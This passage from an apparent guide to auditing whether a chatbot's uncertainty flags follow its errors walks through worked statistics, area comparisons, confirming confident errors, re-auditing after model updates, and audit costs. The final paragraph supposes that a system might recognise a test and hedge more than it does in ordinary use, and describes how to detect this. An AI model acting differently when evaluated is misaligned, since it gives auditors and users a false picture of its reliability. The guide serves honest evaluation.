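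| Area | Lists naming it | Answers wrong | Answers flagged | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the training cutoff | 80% | 70% | 90% | 63 of 70 | 27 of 30 | −11 to +16 points |
| Medical advice | 70% | 5% | 50% | 5 of 10 | 95 of 190 | −27 to +27 points |
| Details of familiar subjects | 5% | 30% | 3% | 3 of 90 | 7 of 210 | −4 to +6 points |
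| Everything else | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1 of 20 | 19 of 380 | −5 to +19 points |

The auditor must compare the last column with a minimum useful difference chosen in advance, such as 20 points. If the whole interval lies above 20, the flags follow errors within that area closely enough to be useful. If the whole interval lies below 20, they don't. If the interval includes 20, there is too little data to decide.

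By this rule, the flags fail on recent events, on details of familiar subjects and, narrowly, on everything else. For medical advice, the auditor can't tell, because with only ten errors the equal percentages are compatible both with useless flags and with a difference of 27 points. Cacioli also allows for an undecided result in a check of whether models withdraw their wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96% of its wrong answers, above the 95% threshold for failing, but Cacioli classed the result as indeterminate because there were only 24 errors.

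Next, the auditor compares pairs of areas to see whether the flags track error rates or ease of naming. Medical advice and "everything else" have the same error rate of 5%, so if flags tracked errors, they would be about equally common in both. The system flags 50% of its medical answers and 5% of the others, a difference of 45 points (interval 38 to 52). In the other useful pair, details of familiar subjects and "everything else" are equally hard to name, but the system is wrong six times as often on the details. If flags tracked errors, they would be much more common there. Instead, the system flags 3% of its answers about details and 5% of the others. That small drop could be chance, but the interval rules out an increase of more than about 2 points. Both comparisons suggest that the flags track ease of naming.

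High stakes could also explain the medical flags, since developers may want a system to warn about medicine even if it is rarely wrong there. The auditor needs a high-stakes area that few people list, such as the safety of climbing anchors, to separate the two explanations. If the system flags answers there as often as in medicine, the stakes are the more likely cause. With twenty or more areas, the auditor can also calculate the partial correlation between flag rate and ease of naming, controlling for error rate.

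When an audit compares many areas, some differences will look significant by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. When *evalci* (2026) corrected a public ranking of models in a similar way, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

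The last comparison is between the flags and the usual warnings about chatbots. A user who checks all 220 of the invented system's flagged answers will find 72 errors. A user who follows the warnings instead could check all 100 answers about recent events and 120 random medical answers, and would find about 70 + 6 = 76 errors, so the flags do slightly worse. A user who had the audit's results could do better by checking the 100 answers about recent events and 120 about details of familiar subjects, which would find about 70 + 36 = 106 errors.

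An auditor who has other models' answers to the same questions can set a stricter baseline within each area by checking the questions that most of those models got wrong. If checking the same number of flagged answers turns up more errors, that is evidence that the system has some information about its own errors. The list from step 2 likewise needs to be compared with the system's answers about AI systems in general.

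### Step 6: search for confident errors and confirm them

The areas in step 5 are ones the auditor thought of. The auditor can search for others, but should leave the errors found this way out of the counts in step 5 and confirm them on fresh questions. Suppose a search inside "everything else" shows that the system gave unflagged wrong answers to 18 of 25 questions about local parking rules. The auditor writes a rule for what counts as a question about parking rules, draws 100 new ones and finds 22 errors, one of them flagged. The error rate is 22%, with an interval of 15% to 31%. This is much lower than the 72% in the search but well above the 5% for the rest of "everything else", so parking rules should become a separate area.

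The auditor can use the lists collected in step 3 to measure how easy the new area is to name, if someone kept the original wording. Asking new people after the discovery would be riskier because the auditor's question might give away the answer.

### Step 7: repeat after each update

A new version of the model may make different errors and flag them differently. The auditor should ask both versions the original questions and compare the answers question by question, which removes the noise that a new set of questions would add. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks such comparisons by also comparing two samples of answers from the same model, where any difference must be noise. If the old version flags 3 of 90 errors in one run and 6 in the next, a similar change after an update is weak evidence that the model's flagging has changed. The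 method also sets in advance how small a difference must be for the two versions to count as equivalent.

The auditor needs fresh questions as well, since the developer may have trained the new version on the old ones. If the error rate on details of familiar subjects has fallen from 30% to 10%, finding 96 errors will take 960 questions instead of 320. Providers may also change a model without announcing it. Asking a small fixed set of questions every day, as Full Fact does, can show when a full audit is due.

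### Cost, missing ground truth and systems that recognise a test

Marking is likely to be the largest expense. At five minutes an answer, one person would need about nine working weeks to mark the 4,297 answers for a margin of 10 points. Specialist work can cost far more. Bowyer and colleagues cite a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced lawyers reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million. An auditor with little money could start with the wider margin and then add questions where the result was undecided, as long as the original plan includes the rule for adding them. Without that rule, the auditor may be tempted to stop as soon as the results look interesting.

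Some areas, such as advice on a difficult family decision, have no agreed ground truth. Leaving them out would bias the audit towards subjects that are easy to mark. The International Network warns that automating marking similarly favours whatever a machine can score. The auditor can mark the factual claims within answers in these areas, ask several experts, and report how often the experts disagree. If some answers remain disputed, the audit can report the error rate as a range. For example, if experts can't settle 40 of 200 answers and 30 of the other 160 are wrong, the error rate is between 15% and 35%. Where even this is impossible, the audit should list the area as untested.

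A system might also recognise the test and hedge more carefully than usual. This is less likely if the questions are in users' own words, especially if the auditor sends them at irregular times from ordinary accounts. The auditor can look for signs of this behaviour without knowing the correct answers, by comparing the flag rate on test questions with the rate on similar questions in usage logs. If the system flags 22% of its answers in the test but only 8% in ordinary use, the audit has not measured the flags that users see.
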